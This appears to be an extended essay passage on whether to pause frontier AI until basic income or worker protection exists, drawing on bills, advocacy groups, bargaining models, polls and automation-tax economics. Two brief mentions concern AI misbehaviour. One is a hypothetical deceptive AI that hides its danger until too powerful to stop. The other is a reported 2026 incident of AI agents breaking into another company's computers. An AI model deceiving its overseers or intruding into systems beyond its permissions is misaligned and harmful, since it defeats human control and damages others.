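Six months after introducing the Moratorium Act, Sanders proposed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Its pause ends once the new regulator is working, regardless of people's livelihoods, and the summary from Sanders and Casar does not mention jobs, wages or shared wealth.

Roll Call reports that Sanders, in arguing for a pause, warned of a catastrophe on the scale of Chernobyl or a global pandemic. A pause meant to prevent such a catastrophe should end when the danger has passed, and a wealth-sharing condition would prolong it for an unrelated reason.

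The two bills overlap because the September bill's regulator would have to approve advanced systems before their public release, which would partly satisfy the Moratorium Act's requirement for product approval. The September bill would pause advanced AI itself, but that pause could end without anyone receiving any money. The Moratorium Act has a condition about workers but stops only construction. Pausing frontier AI until people have enough to live on would require combining the September bill's pause with the Moratorium Act's condition, which Sanders has not proposed.

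### Basic income with or without a pause

Supporters of basic income have generally responded to calls for a pause by advocating basic income without calling for a pause themselves. In April 2023, a few weeks after the open letter, the Gerald Huff Fund for Humanity (2023), a nonprofit that promotes UBI, proposed using "any pause" to introduce UBI as well as to write safety rules. Under this proposal, the pause could end before UBI was in place. The fund's president, Gisèle Huff, wanted people to share in AI's benefits whether or not they supported the pause. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher who had signed the open letter, endorsed UBI in the same announcement but did not ask for AI development to wait for it.

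In June 2026, BIEN reported that employers had blamed AI for 38,579 of the job cuts they announced in May, or 40% of the total, up from 7% in January. BIEN granted that some companies might be using AI as an excuse for ordinary cost-cutting, and American unemployment was still only 4.3%. BIEN wanted governments to set up a basic income before mass unemployment arrived, but did not propose slowing AI down.

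One reason may be that many of these advocates expect AI to pay for the income. BIEN proposes a public fund that would take stakes in AI companies in return for government support and charge them for scarce electricity, land and water. BIEN considers Sanders' stock tax ethically justified but probably too disruptive to raise the most money for the public. A pause that reduced AI companies' profits would presumably leave such a fund with less money.

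BIEN describes a small trial with the same dependence. Two nonprofits planned to pay $1,000 a month for a year to workers who had lost jobs, pay or opportunities to AI. Their first $300,000 would cover 25 people, and they hoped to expand by persuading profitable AI companies to donate.

*The AI Pledge for Humanity* is a voluntary commitment for people who profit from AI. Signatories promise to put a meaningful part of their AI-related earnings toward a dividend and to campaign for UBI. They include the former presidential candidate Andrew Yang and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. BIEN's *I Just Launched the AI Pledge for Humanity. Here's Why* (2026) says that AI leaders keep calling UBI necessary while little happens.

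Santens (2026), in *A 4-Day Workweek, Medicare for All, and the Tax*, comes closer to a condition on AI itself. Santens, a board member of the Gerald Huff Fund, wants companies that automate to share the gains through a four-day week at full pay, lower prices or payments to displaced workers. Companies that refuse would pay a tax to cover the economic damage. This is a little like a conditional pause for each company, except that companies that fail the condition can continue if they pay the tax.

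### "No AI without UBI"

In the petition *No AI without UBI*, the Income Movement Foundation, an American group that campaigns for basic income, calls for legislation, a share of AI's profits, and a cash dividend large enough to cover people's "most basic needs". It does not ask anyone to stop building AI, although the title suggests a pause that would end once a basic income exists. The petition had 168 signatures, so it would carry little political weight even if the title were taken literally.

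In *Reminder*, Pinchbeck lists UBI and a pause among the demands of a proposed citizens' movement. The pause would cover AI that approaches human-level general intelligence and would last until there are "robust, validated safety measures and governance", whether or not UBI had been introduced.

There appears to be no major proposal to pause AI until a UBI exists or everyone's basic needs are met. A union, a church or a party in a poorer country may have demanded this without attracting much notice. The idea has few organized backers because people who fear that AI could kill everyone would have little reason to end a pause once UBI payments began, and many people who want a UBI are counting on AI to fund it. The Moratorium Act comes closest, but Congress could satisfy it while many Americans were still poor.

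### Using job losses to win a ban

In *Automation and Its Discontents*, the philosophers Sterri and Skjelbred propose connecting livelihoods to a pause in almost the opposite way. They want a long-lasting ban on advanced AI research because they think it may be necessary for human survival. An earlier proposal was to let AI accidents happen and use the public's alarm to win a ban. Sterri and Skjelbred doubt this would work, since companies can dismiss a small accident as a fixable glitch, a very large one may come too late, and a deceptive AI might cause no accidents until it was too powerful to stop.

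Some advocates of a pause would use anger over unemployment to build support for a ban. They argue that if AI replaces workers quickly, the anger will spread to unions and small businesses that rarely think about AI safety. Labor movements already have members in many countries, so they could press several governments at once. The job losses would have to be fast, because if jobs disappear slowly, new kinds of work have time to appear, politicians can offer small concessions, and people who lose their jobs may blame themselves for not having learned new skills.

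Sterri and Skjelbred suggest that, in the short run, people who want a ban might support faster automation and oppose policies that soften it, such as labor protections, taxes on AI deployment and universal basic income. "Workers need to feel the pain to rise to the occasion," they write. In this strategy, protecting workers too early could prevent a ban, whereas under the Moratorium Act their protection is part of what ends the pause.

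The authors call the strategy "at the very least, ethically dubious". They defend it by arguing that society already lets companies replace workers with machines, partly because automation benefits almost everyone in the long run. That defense is weak here, because the strategy uses workers' hardship to stop the technology whose long-run benefits are supposed to justify that hardship. The authors also admit that mass unemployment could help authoritarians, raise the risk of war and give more skilled people a motive to misuse AI. People who did nothing to prevent automation would also find it hard to lead an uprising against it, so the authors imagine some members of the AI safety community speeding automation up while others organize the backlash. They wonder whether this could work if the public found out.

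Another problem is that AI could become dangerous before it puts many people out of work. Sterri and Skjelbred reply that powerful models cost so much to develop that investors will insist on profitable products along the way, which should bring rapid automation first. Events in 2026 count somewhat against them. In May, American unemployment was 4.3% and had not risen. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's computers. The break-in was far from a threat to human survival, but it was an alarming loss of control that came before any mass unemployment.

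The ban would not have to be permanent. Sterri and Skjelbred hope that labor movements would allow safety research to continue, so that the ban could end once advanced AI would neither endanger human survival nor cause mass unemployment. A basic income of any size would not meet that condition by itself, because people who had lost their jobs would still be out of work.

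## Whether stopping AI would bring about social provision

A pause that lasts until people's needs are met passes test 2 only if stopping AI helps to meet those needs, or at least doesn't make them harder to meet. A country that halts a rich industry to feed people could lose the income it needs to do so.

Those who link a pause to social provision may see the pause as leverage. Companies want to build AI and legislators want growth, so on this view they would have to grant provision to get the pause lifted. This argument works only if the pause hurts someone with the power to grant provision. Or they may think that a country with hungry people should not spend its money and talent on smarter machines. In that case, a pause helps only if the money and talent it frees are put to good use.

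### Why a worse default buys a bigger deal

The bargaining argument rests on a well-known model. In *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, Romer and Rosenthal (1978) studied local votes on public spending, in which a school board or highway department proposes a budget and voters can only accept or reject it. If they reject it, they get a default already set by law, such as last year's budget or no money at all. The proposer, called the agenda setter, wants to spend as much as possible.

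Suppose social spending is measured on a scale from 0 to 100 and one pivotal legislator decides the vote. She wants 40 and dislikes overshooting as much as undershooting. If the default is 20, rejecting a proposal leaves her 20 points short, so she will accept anything up to 60, which is 20 points too much. If the default falls to 0, she will accept up to 80, so the setter can get 20 points more even though the legislator's preference hasn't changed. If the default is 40, she already has what she wants, and the setter can't get any increase.

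Economists were able to test this in Oregon's school districts. For years, if voters rejected a district's budget, its funding was set by a formula based on its 1916 spending, which often left it with very little money or none. From 1987 to 1990, the default was at least the previous year's budget. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal found in *The twilight of the setter?* that this safety net sharply limited the districts' power to scare voters into approving large budgets.

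An AI pause worsens the outcome if no bill passes, without changing social spending. Romer and Rosenthal's closest example is a highway department that wants to replace an old bridge. The worse the old bridge is, the more voters will pay for a new one. Suppose the pivotal legislator's ideal budget is 40, current spending is 20, and the pause bothers her as much as a budget 15 points from her ideal. If nothing passes, she is as badly off as if the budget were 35 points from her ideal, so she will accept a budget of up to 75 to end the pause.

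| The legislator's view of the pause | How bad the default is for her | Spending she would accept in a deal that lets AI go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| There is no pause | 20 | 20 to 60 |
| She dislikes it (15 points) | 35 | 5 to 75 |
| She likes it (10 points) | 10 | 30 to 50 |
| She likes it a lot (more than 20 points) | Better than her ideal budget with AI | None |

The second row shows a risk in using a pause this way. The range widens in both directions, so a painful default helps whoever makes the offer. If allies of the AI industry write the proposal, they can offer her 5, which is a cut, and she will accept it to get AI back. To prevent this, the Moratorium Act lists what the deal must contain, but a later Congress could ignore the list.

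Control of the agenda may matter even more than the default policy. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) models a setter who can keep making proposals, adapting each one to whatever passed last. Under fairly broad conditions, the setter gets her favorite outcome whatever the initial default was. If Congress works more like this model, campaigners who control the agenda don't need a pause, and a pause won't help those who don't control it.

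### The legislator has to vote for the pause first

Oregon's voters inherited their default from 1916, but a national pause has to pass Congress, where the deciding vote may well belong to the same legislator the pause is meant to pressure. Suppose she wants spending at 40. It is now at 20, and if she votes for the pause she may end up accepting 75, which is further from what she wants, so she votes no. A majority for 40 already exists, so getting it doesn't require stopping AI.

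Defenders of the bargaining argument can reply that majorities change. A majority in Congress that favors social provision could pass a pause and then lose the next election, leaving the pause as its successors' default. A sympathetic president could veto a repeal. But the first majority could have used the same votes to pass social provision itself, which would have been just as hard to repeal. It would choose the pause only if its members could agree on stopping AI but not on what to ask for in return.

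That may be realistic, since a pause could be easier to pass than a tax. Stopping construction appeals to people who have no interest in redistribution, such as Josh Hawley. But when the Moratorium Act appeared in Congress, Daly (2026), in *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium*, reported that most lawmakers in both parties had rejected the idea. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Sanders pitches bill to block data centers* called the bill "all but certain to fail". About a dozen states were considering construction bans at the time, but the bills that advanced mostly helped state governments gather information. The midterms have since improved the odds.

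A better reply is that the people who restrict AI need not be the ones who bear the burden. A county board can refuse a data center without asking Congress, and the refusal still hurts the company. After enough refusals, the industry itself might ask for a national settlement. A governor could put similar pressure on a legislature. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) reports that Texas governor-elect Gina Hinojosa had urged her opponent, the sitting governor, to impose a moratorium until the legislature could meet and pass restrictions. Even a threat might have some effect. Brad Carson, who runs a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that "plan B is Bernie" if the White House couldn't get its own light rules passed.

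Local pressure has little to do with social provision. A county can demand lower power bills or a new road, but it has no reason to hold out for a national basic income. The industry can also build in towns that accept it, or ask Congress to overrule the places that refuse. The White House already wants Congress to override state AI laws that it considers too burdensome. The industry can spend money on elections too, and the Inquirer reported that industry-funded committees planned to spend tens of millions of dollars on the midterms. For a company that wanted to end a pause, political spending would cost much less than giving up half its stock to Sanders' wealth fund.

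### The budget sequester and the dockworkers' strike

In August 2011, Congress passed the Budget Control Act, which created a committee of six Democrats and six Republicans to find at least $1.2 trillion in savings over ten years. If the committee failed, automatic cuts known as the sequester would make the savings instead. Half would come from defense, which Republicans especially wanted to protect, and half from other programs, which mattered more to Democrats. Congress deliberately made this default painful and crude so that both parties would agree on something better.

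The committee gave up that November, and after a two-month postponement the cuts began in March 2013. Neither party could make a take-it-or-leave-it offer, as an Oregon school board could, because each needed the other's votes. Many Republicans preferred the sequester to higher taxes, and many Democrats preferred it to cuts in benefits such as Medicare. Both sides also had more than a year before the cuts began, with an election in between that might improve their bargaining position.

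Congress's response to the automatic federal budget cuts of 2013 is a bad sign for an AI pause. In April, the cuts forced air traffic controllers to take unpaid days off, which delayed flights, and within a week both chambers had passed a fix. Congress passed no similar fix for Head Start, which provides preschool for poor children and lost tens of thousands of places that year. Under an AI pause, the early exemptions would probably go to the military, hospitals and any other group that could make the delay a problem for Congress. Each exemption would leave one fewer powerful group pressing for a deal.

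Dockworkers on the American East and Gulf coasts did much better. About 45,000 members of the International Longshoremen's Association went on strike on October 1, 2024, and returned to work three days later, after employers offered raises of about 62% over six years. The two sides had still not agreed on automation, and the union could strike again when the extended contract expired in mid-January. They reached a deal a week before that deadline, and the members ratified it in February 2025. The deal bars fully automated equipment from the ports and allows employers to introduce partly automated machinery only with job guarantees.

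The union was withholding its own members' labor, so it didn't need anybody's vote to start. The employers lost business from the first day and had the power to grant what the union wanted, whereas an AI company can't grant anyone national health care. The people who could stop frontier AI by walking out are its researchers and the electricians who wire its data centers. Some researchers might do it over safety, given that more than 1,000 employees signed the letter on pacing, but there is little sign that they would do it for a basic income. The electricians would be giving up their pay.

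The protection the dockworkers won also covers only dockworkers. Other unions could strike to limit AI in their own workplaces, but this would not help people without jobs, who cannot strike.

### The protest at the Apollo launch

Ralph Abernathy made a famous case for the priority argument on July 15, 1969, the day before Apollo 11 left for the Moon. Abernathy, who had taken over the Southern Christian Leadership Conference after Martin Luther King's murder, led 25 poor families and a mule-drawn wagon to the Kennedy Space Center. *Why Civil Rights Activists Protested the Moon Landing* (Niiler, 2019) recounts that the marchers' signs compared the $12 a day it cost to feed an astronaut with the $8 that would feed a child. Abernathy told the head of NASA, Thomas Paine, that a fifth of the population lacked adequate food, clothing, shelter and medical care, and that the space money should go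 to them.

Paine, the head of NASA, replied that if NASA could solve poverty by not pushing the launch button, it would not push it. But according to Smithsonian Magazine's *While NASA Was Landing on the Moon*, he thought the problem of poverty made Apollo look like "child's play". He had an interest in believing this, since Congress could have moved some of NASA's budget to food programs. He was right, though, that canceling the launch would not by itself have fed anyone.

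Abernathy wanted seats at the launch for ten families, NASA's support for the movement against poverty, and its engineers' help with hunger. He did not ask NASA to cancel the launch. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution quotes his colleague Hosea Williams as saying, "We do not oppose the Moon shot." The Nation's *Space Is Not Black* describes a civil rights group that went further, picketing NASA's center in Houston during the previous mission and demanding that the money for Moon bases go to housing instead.

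NASA engineers did adapt spacecraft sensors to measure air pollution in cities and turn spacecraft insulation into walls and windows for public housing. The historian Neil Maher told Niiler that this work was "more of an advertising effort".

The government then cut back the Moon program. By 1970 NASA had dropped its last three planned landings, and President Nixon turned down a Moon base, saying that problems on Earth also had a claim on the country's resources. The last astronauts left the Moon in December 1972. The poverty rate among Black Americans, which Smithsonian Magazine puts at 31.1% in 1969, was still about 31% in the mid-1970s. A war and a recession in the same years make it hard to tell how the cuts affected poverty. Poverty among the elderly did fall sharply over the period, largely because Congress raised Social Security payments, which it could have done without cutting the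 Moon program.

Sylvia Drew Ivie, who was a civil rights lawyer in 1969, told Smithsonian Magazine fifty years later that the country had had enough money to do both but lacked the desire. She pointed out that the Watts neighborhood of Los Angeles had one grocery store in 1965 and still had one in 2019.

### Where AI's money and talent would go

Apollo was publicly funded, so the government could have spent the money on poverty relief instead. In 1969, the head of a poverty program in Michigan compared the government to a man who spends his pay on another set of electric trains while his children have no shoes. Most spending on AI, however, is private. If the government stops companies from spending more on AI, they may save the money or spend it on something else, leaving people's basic needs unmet.

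Investors who couldn't put their money into AI would look for the next best return, perhaps in real estate, government bonds or data centers abroad. Companies that borrow to build data centers would borrow less, so some of the money would never be raised. A tax could send part of the money to the poor, but the benefit would then come from the tax rather than the pause.

Ruddock cites an estimate that the cost of Texas' sales tax exemption for data centers is approaching $3.3 billion. Matthew Rodriguez, an organizer in El Paso, complained to her that the same people who close schools for lack of money are "giving billions to data centers". His complaint is very close to Abernathy's, but here the money is the state's to spend. However, the exemption costs the state money only when companies buy equipment. If a moratorium stops the purchases, Texas has no sales tax to collect on them, and the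 schools are no better off. Senator-elect James Talarico wants to end the exemption, which would raise money only if companies kept building.

Labor and electricity are more promising than cash. An electrician who isn't wiring a data center could wire apartments, though someone would have to pay for the apartments. Freed electricity could help people without a new law. Daly reports that a typical AI data center uses as much electricity as 100,000 households, so where the grid is strained, building fewer of them should hold down everyone's bills. Poor households spend a larger share of their income on power, so this would help with a basic need, although most have bigger worries, such as rent.

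The talent would be harder to redirect. In his 1977 book *The Moon and the Ghetto*, the economist Richard Nelson asked why a country that could put people on the Moon couldn't provide safety, health and good schools to many of its citizens. *Can a Moonshot Fix Poverty After All?*, in Issues in Science and Technology, summarizes his answer. The people behind Apollo largely agreed on what they wanted, built on technology that already worked, and could easily tell success from failure, and the public only had to pay for it. With poverty, people disagree about the causes and about what would count as ending it, and the remedies involve everybody.

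Nelson (2002), in *On the Uneven Evolution of Human Know-How*, traces part of the difference to testing. An aircraft designer can try a wing in a wind tunnel and discard a bad one cheaply, whereas Nelson is not sure that anyone has become much better at educating children over the last century. AI researchers are used to experiments that produce a score, and if a housing department hired a few hundred of them, they would find very little work there that can be scored this way.

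The economist Mariana Mazzucato has argued that governments could pursue social goals the way NASA pursued the Moon. A sympathetic review in Issues in Science and Technology finds that she doesn't show how the approach would carry over to those goals. Her case is stronger for cash payments than for most other social goals, because governments already know how to send checks but lack the votes to do it. Nelson's doubts apply more to housing, schooling and physical health, which the cash in the OpenResearch study did not measurably improve.

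### What the polls and the November votes show

*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), an Associated Press article, describes an October poll in which 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to protect the country's workforce. Since 64% and 80% add up to 144%, at least about 44% must hold both views. But people can hold both without thinking that AI should wait until workers are protected.

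CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported that Americans in a September poll wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Many Americans also worry about something other than jobs. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in the same month that 73% were concerned about a possible threat to human survival.

Public support for social provision depends on the kind. CSAIP, a group that works on spreading AI's gains, asked 56,000 people about 79 economic policies and gave them short arguments for and against each one. CSAIP's *What 56,000 Americans told us about AI policy* (2026) reports that 61 policies still had more supporters than opponents afterward. Respondents had to choose a side, which probably makes opinion look firmer than it is. They liked job retraining and other help for workers much more than income support or new taxes. Universal basic income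 may have less support. In a 2020 Pew Research Center survey, taken before most people had used a chatbot, 54% opposed giving every adult $1,000 a month and 45% favored it.

On November 3, some voters had a chance to stop data center construction. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) cites CNBC's count of 41 local measures in 10 states and a Bloomberg report that only one town voted in favor of data centers. The measures varied considerably. Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) lists bans, megawatt limits, zoning votes and advisory questions among the types it tracks. The votes also took place where data centers were already in dispute, so the results are a poor guide to the whole country.

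The voters' reasons were mostly local too. In *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, Betz (2026) mentions electricity costs, local control and the rapid expansion of AI infrastructure. In *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, Mahoney (2026) found anger over utility costs and pollution. Someone could vote against a data center whether they support or oppose a basic income.

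The results support the claim that a halt can win where a tax might not. They also suggest that many voters would be content to leave the halt in place, like the legislators in the last two rows of the table. Campaigners for provision would get less from these voters than from someone desperate to have AI back. The industry would have to offer these voters more, if they were willing to deal at all, and would presumably address what they were angry about. Daly reports that Google, Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI and other companies had already promised President Trump in March to build or buy new power sources for their data centers and to cover the cost of upgrading infrastructure.

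## Whether slowing AI protects displaced workers

A pause could help workers by giving them time, even if it never led to a basic income. An insurance clerk with ten years to leave a shrinking occupation can retrain, wait for a good opening or reach retirement, while one with ten months has to take whatever job is available. In several economists' models, companies automate too fast or too much when nobody properly compensates displaced workers.

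These models are the closest thing in economics to a case for a pause that ends once people are provided for, because in most of them good enough compensation removes the reason to slow down. But the papers recommend temporary taxes and gradual change rather than a halt. These measures are meant to slow companies' use of the technology, while a frontier pause would stop its development.

### Workers who cannot borrow

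*Inefficient Automation* (Beraja and Zorzi, 2024) starts from the facts that people whose occupations disappear take a long time to find new ones and can't borrow much in the meantime. Suppose a bookkeeper earns $60,000 until software takes over her work. She lives on $30,000 a year for three years while she retrains, and then earns $55,000 in a hospital's billing office. She would like to borrow against the later salary to keep paying her rent, and someone with savings might gain from lending to her. But she has no collateral and no guarantee of the new job, so no one lends to her.

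The bookkeeper's employer decides when to automate by weighing costs and profits at the market interest rate, at which a dollar today is worth only slightly more than a dollar in three years. Today's dollar is worth far more to the bookkeeper, because automation cuts her income early, when she can least afford it. The employer has no reason to take this into account, so it automates too soon. In Beraja and Zorzi's model, the government slows automation even though it has no motive to redistribute income.

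To estimate the best speed, they fitted the model to the American economy since 1980, a period when machines and software took over routine jobs. Without intervention, automation gets halfway to its final level in 16 years. The best tax on investment in automation lengthens that to 22 years. The tax starts at about 5%, rises to around 7% over a decade, then falls close to zero by year 25.

Workers in the automated occupations gain the equivalent of 0.80% more consumption, or $400 a year for someone who spends $50,000. Other workers lose 0.19% and later generations lose 0.08%. The net gain for society is 0.20%, or $100 a year on the same spending. In an earlier version of *Inefficient Automation*, Beraja and Zorzi (2022) estimated the gain at about 4% and recommended slowing automation to half speed or less. The revisions kept the mechanism but cut the estimated gain by a factor of 20, so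 its size evidently depends heavily on the model's design.

Slowing automation still brings some gain even with fairly generous social insurance. The published model already includes unemployment benefits and a progressive income tax. In the 2022 version, Beraja and Zorzi also modeled a $10,000 payment to each displaced worker, which helped less than slowing automation because a single payment does little for someone who runs short of money years later. In the published version, they calculate that helping workers as much through wage supplements alone would cost $19,116 for the average affected worker and roughly $1.1 trillion in total. That is about 40 times the long-run value of the federal program for workers who lose their jobs to foreign trade, at its 2022 budget.

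If the government could and would compensate workers fully, it would have no reason to tax automation. Beraja and Zorzi therefore treat the tax as a second-best policy, the best available when the ideal remedy is out of reach. A slowdown justified this way would pass test 3 (meeting the condition removes the reason for pausing) if the condition were full compensation. The slowdown would also end once workers had moved to other occupations, even if they were never compensated.

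Lehr and Restrepo (2024), in *Optimal Gradualism*, arrive at a similar tax for a different reason. In their model, the government values an extra dollar more when it goes to someone whose income has just fallen. They estimate that workers left routine jobs at only 2.7% a year, so half would still be there after about 25 years. The best tax on automation would have been 7.5% to 10% from 1985 to 1995 and would then have fallen, reaching 1% by 2020 in the version with the fastest phase-out. Automation left routine workers 1% to 3% worse off, whereas with the tax they would have lost nothing and might have gained up to 1%.

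Lehr and Restrepo would also drop the tax if the government could pay exactly the people technology had hurt, but those people are hard to identify in practice. A clerk whose branch closes may have lost her job to software, a merger or a bad manager. Lehr and Restrepo cite an estimate that for every dollar workers lost to import competition, payments from the trade program rose by less than one cent.

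Broader programs such as a UBI avoid this problem. But Lehr and Restrepo find that a government limited to broad programs should still tax automation temporarily. More generous benefits require higher taxes on earnings, which discourage work, whereas a tax on machines raises wages in the jobs that machines threaten. In their model, a UBI would weaken the case for slowing automation but not eliminate it.

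### The queue for retraining

Levy Yeyati (2026), in *Too fast to adjust*, holds the total amount of automation constant and changes only how quickly it arrives. Speed matters because retraining requires instructors, course places and counselors, and no country can add them overnight. In this model, the number of displaced workers who move into new jobs each year is

M = Z(1 − exp(−rU/Z))

U is the number of displaced workers still searching or retraining. Z is capacity, the most people the system could move into new jobs in a year. The rate at which each worker would finish without crowding is r. Levy Yeyati uses federal training records to set r at 1.26 a year, which means a wait of about nine and a half months. The function exp raises e, about 2.718, to the power in the brackets.

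When the queue is short, M is close to rU and everyone finishes at the normal pace. When it is very long, M approaches the capacity, Z, and each newcomer mostly makes everyone else wait longer. In Levy Yeyati's main scenario, capacity is 2.625% of the workforce a year. If 1% of the workforce is in the queue, about 1% of the workforce gets through each year, and the typical wait is a year. If 5% is in the queue, 2.4% gets through each year, and the wait is about two years.

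Some of them give up and move onto disability benefits or into early retirement. Levy Yeyati compares two paths on which machines eventually take over 35% of all work. On the slow one, adoption takes 14.6 years to climb from 10% to 90% of its final level, and job losses peak at 2.6% of the workforce a year. On the fast one, the climb takes 4.4 years and the peak is 8.75%. The share of displaced workers who leave the labor force permanently is 8% on the slow path and 26% on the fast one. Since just under a third of the workforce loses a job either way, the difference amounts to almost 6% of all workers. (The 8% is not a prediction. Levy Yeyati chose the model's settings to match it to a 2024 survey of people who had lost their jobs.)

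The fast path also delivers the benefits of AI sooner. Judged by welfare, it is worth taking if full adoption would raise productivity by more than 7.2% from its starting level. Judged by market output, the threshold is 12.0%. The welfare threshold is lower because it includes the value of time for people who stop working, set at 58% of the earnings they give up. Levy Yeyati compares these thresholds with two scenarios based on work at the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. A productivity gain of about 4% falls below both thresholds, while a gain of about 9% exceeds only the welfare threshold.

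Someone who expects AI to raise productivity by 30% would choose the fast path on either measure. But an AI that powerful might also replace more workers. If machines eventually took over 45% of work instead of 35%, the welfare threshold would rise from 7.2% to 9.9%.

Like Beraja and Zorzi's employer, companies in this model ignore a cost that falls on other people. Each additional worker laid off at the peak lengthens the wait for everyone else, which costs them a total of 1.29 years of average earnings. For a layoff five years after the peak, the cost is 0.46 years. A government could make companies pay this cost, or it could enlarge the training system. Doubling training capacity lowers the productivity gain needed to justify the fast path to 3.4% in welfare terms, so a country with enough training places would have less reason to slow down.

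Nobody has measured how many displaced workers can move into new jobs each year, which is the argument's weak point. Levy Yeyati tries several values, and the main one would mean roughly 4.5 million Americans a year. The main federal training program trained 37,119 laid-off workers in its 2024 program year, although most people who lose a job find another without its help.

### Companies that lay off each other's customers

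When a company replaces workers with AI, those workers have less to spend as consumers. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) shows how this can leave even the companies' owners worse off. Its model has N identical companies, each choosing the share *a* of its jobs to automate. Each automated job saves *s*, the wage minus the cost of the AI. Companies automate the easiest jobs first, so the cost of fitting AI into the next job is *k* times *a*, where *k* measures how quickly the difficulty rises.

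Each automated job also costs the industry some sales. If a displaced worker recovers only part of the lost wage, and would have spent some of the rest on the industry's products, the lost sales per job are

ℓ = (share of income spent on the industry) × (share of the wage not recovered) × (wage)

These losses are spread evenly over all N companies, so the one that automates bears only ℓ/N. It keeps automating until the next job would save it nothing:

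s − ℓ/N − ka = 0, so a = (s − ℓ/N)/k

If the owners could all decide together, they would count the whole loss and stop at a = (s − ℓ)/k. The difference is the excess automation:

ℓ(1 − 1/N)/k

A monopolist has no excess, because it bears the whole loss itself. With more competitors, the excess grows.

In the paper's example, the wage is 1 and the AI costs 0.3, so automating a job saves 0.7. Displaced workers recover 30% of their lost wages and would have spent half of the rest on the industry's products, so the industry loses 0.35 in demand for each job automated. With a very large number of companies and *k* set at 1, each company automates 70% of its jobs, twice the 35% that would be best for the owners as a group.

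| Share of jobs automated | Owners' profit per job, compared with no automation | Workers' income per job |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.00 |
| 35% (best for owners jointly) | +0.06 | 0.76 |
| 70% (each company for itself) | 0 | 0.51 |

The owners end the race with the same profits they began with, because the lost sales and the cost of installing AI cancel out the savings. They would have done just as well under a complete ban and better by automating half as much. But no company gains by holding back alone, since it would still lose sales to its rivals' layoffs and would miss the savings. The workers would prefer the ban. In this example, a government that gave at least a third of the weight to workers' income and the rest to profits would allow no automation.

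The strength of this argument for a halt depends on the basic model's assumption that AI produces exactly as much as the worker it replaces, so automation never adds to the supply of anything. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas also consider AI that produces more than a worker. Excess automation then increases, because each company now automates partly to take its rivals' customers, and when they all do so, none gains any. But Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas concede that their measure of welfare leaves out the benefit of lower prices, which let people buy more with each dollar. If AI made food and medicine much cheaper, that benefit could outweigh everything in the table.

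The basic model also assumes that owners spend none of their profits in the industry, and it has no central bank to cut interest rates when layoffs reduce spending. It covers a single period, so it can show how much companies automate but not how quickly.

A UBI does not reduce excess automation. It gives the public more to spend, but each company gets its share of that spending whether or not it automates, so automating one more job is as profitable as before. If the higher profits attracted new competitors, excess automation would increase. A payment that goes only to displaced workers does reduce it, because it replaces more of their lost wages. If it replaced the whole wage, demand would not fall and the excess would disappear. So a pause adopted to prevent excess automation would fail test 3 if it ended when a UBI began, but would pass if it ended when displaced workers had full wage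 insurance.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas' preferred remedy is a tax on each automated job, equal to the sales that the company's rivals lose. In the example, the tax is 35% of the worker's wage, which would more than double the cost of using AI for the job. This is far heavier than the 5% to 10% taxes in the other two models. The revenue could pay for retraining, which would gradually shrink the problem. They think a tax authority could use payroll and purchasing records to estimate how much each company had automated.

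### Slowing the use of AI or its development

None of these economists proposes stopping automation, and Lehr and Restrepo's analysis helps explain why. A small tax deters only the uses of AI that barely save money, so it costs the economy very little. As the tax rises, it starts to block uses that save a lot, and a ban blocks them all. Beraja and Zorzi suggest that governments could start by withdrawing the tax breaks many now give for investment in machines, as South Korea has partly done, or by making companies pay severance when they automate.

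The taxes also apply to companies that use the technology, whereas a pause on frontier AI applies to companies that develop it. Lehr and Restrepo find that this makes a big difference. Suppose a company uses software for 100 tasks at $50 each. A 10% tax adds $5 to each task. The company gives five tasks back to workers, because the software was saving less than $5 on each, and pays $475 in tax on the other 95. The economy loses at most $25, and the government has $475 to give to displaced workers.

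Now suppose there is no tax, but slower technical progress leaves the software 10% more expensive to run. Workers get back the same five tasks, so they are equally protected, but the extra $475 pays for chips and electricity and nobody can redistribute it. Lehr and Restrepo estimate that slower progress would have brought no overall gain in the case of routine jobs, even without a tax on automation. They also show that if the best tax is already in place, faster progress always makes society better off. These results count against a pause whose only purpose is to protect workers. They don't address the case for a pause on safety grounds, because the model doesn't include dangerous AI.

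A pause on training would also leave existing models in use, and some companies that had been waiting for a better model might decide to go ahead with the current one. Levy Yeyati's model gives a feel for what could happen. Yearly job losses at the peak equal the share of work that AI will eventually take over, times a number for the speed of adoption, divided by four. That speed is 0.3 on the slow path and 1 on the fast one. Suppose a pause kept AI from ever taking over more than 25% of work instead of 35%, but companies adopted existing models at the fast speed:

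- Pause on development, fast adoption: 0.25 × 1 ÷ 4 = 6.25% of the workforce a year
- No pause, slow adoption: 0.35 × 0.3 ÷ 4 = 2.6% of the workforce a year

Fewer people would lose their jobs in total under the pause, but at the worst point the queue for retraining would grow more than twice as fast. The 25% figure is only an illustration. If existing models could do very little of the work future models will do, a pause would protect workers much better. Even then, several years of improvements might reach employers at once when the pause ended.

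A moratorium on data centers falls somewhere in between. It would make computing power scarcer, which would raise the price of using AI as well as training it. That resembles a tax on use, except that the extra money would go to the owners of existing data centers.

The best argument for a pause over a tax is practical. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, while millions of businesses could use them. A tax authority would have to work out whether a law firm that hired no new paralegals this year had automated paralegal work or just had fewer clients. A government that can't reliably tell the difference might find a pause easier to run, even if a tax would be better in theory.

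### Whether office workers need the same protection

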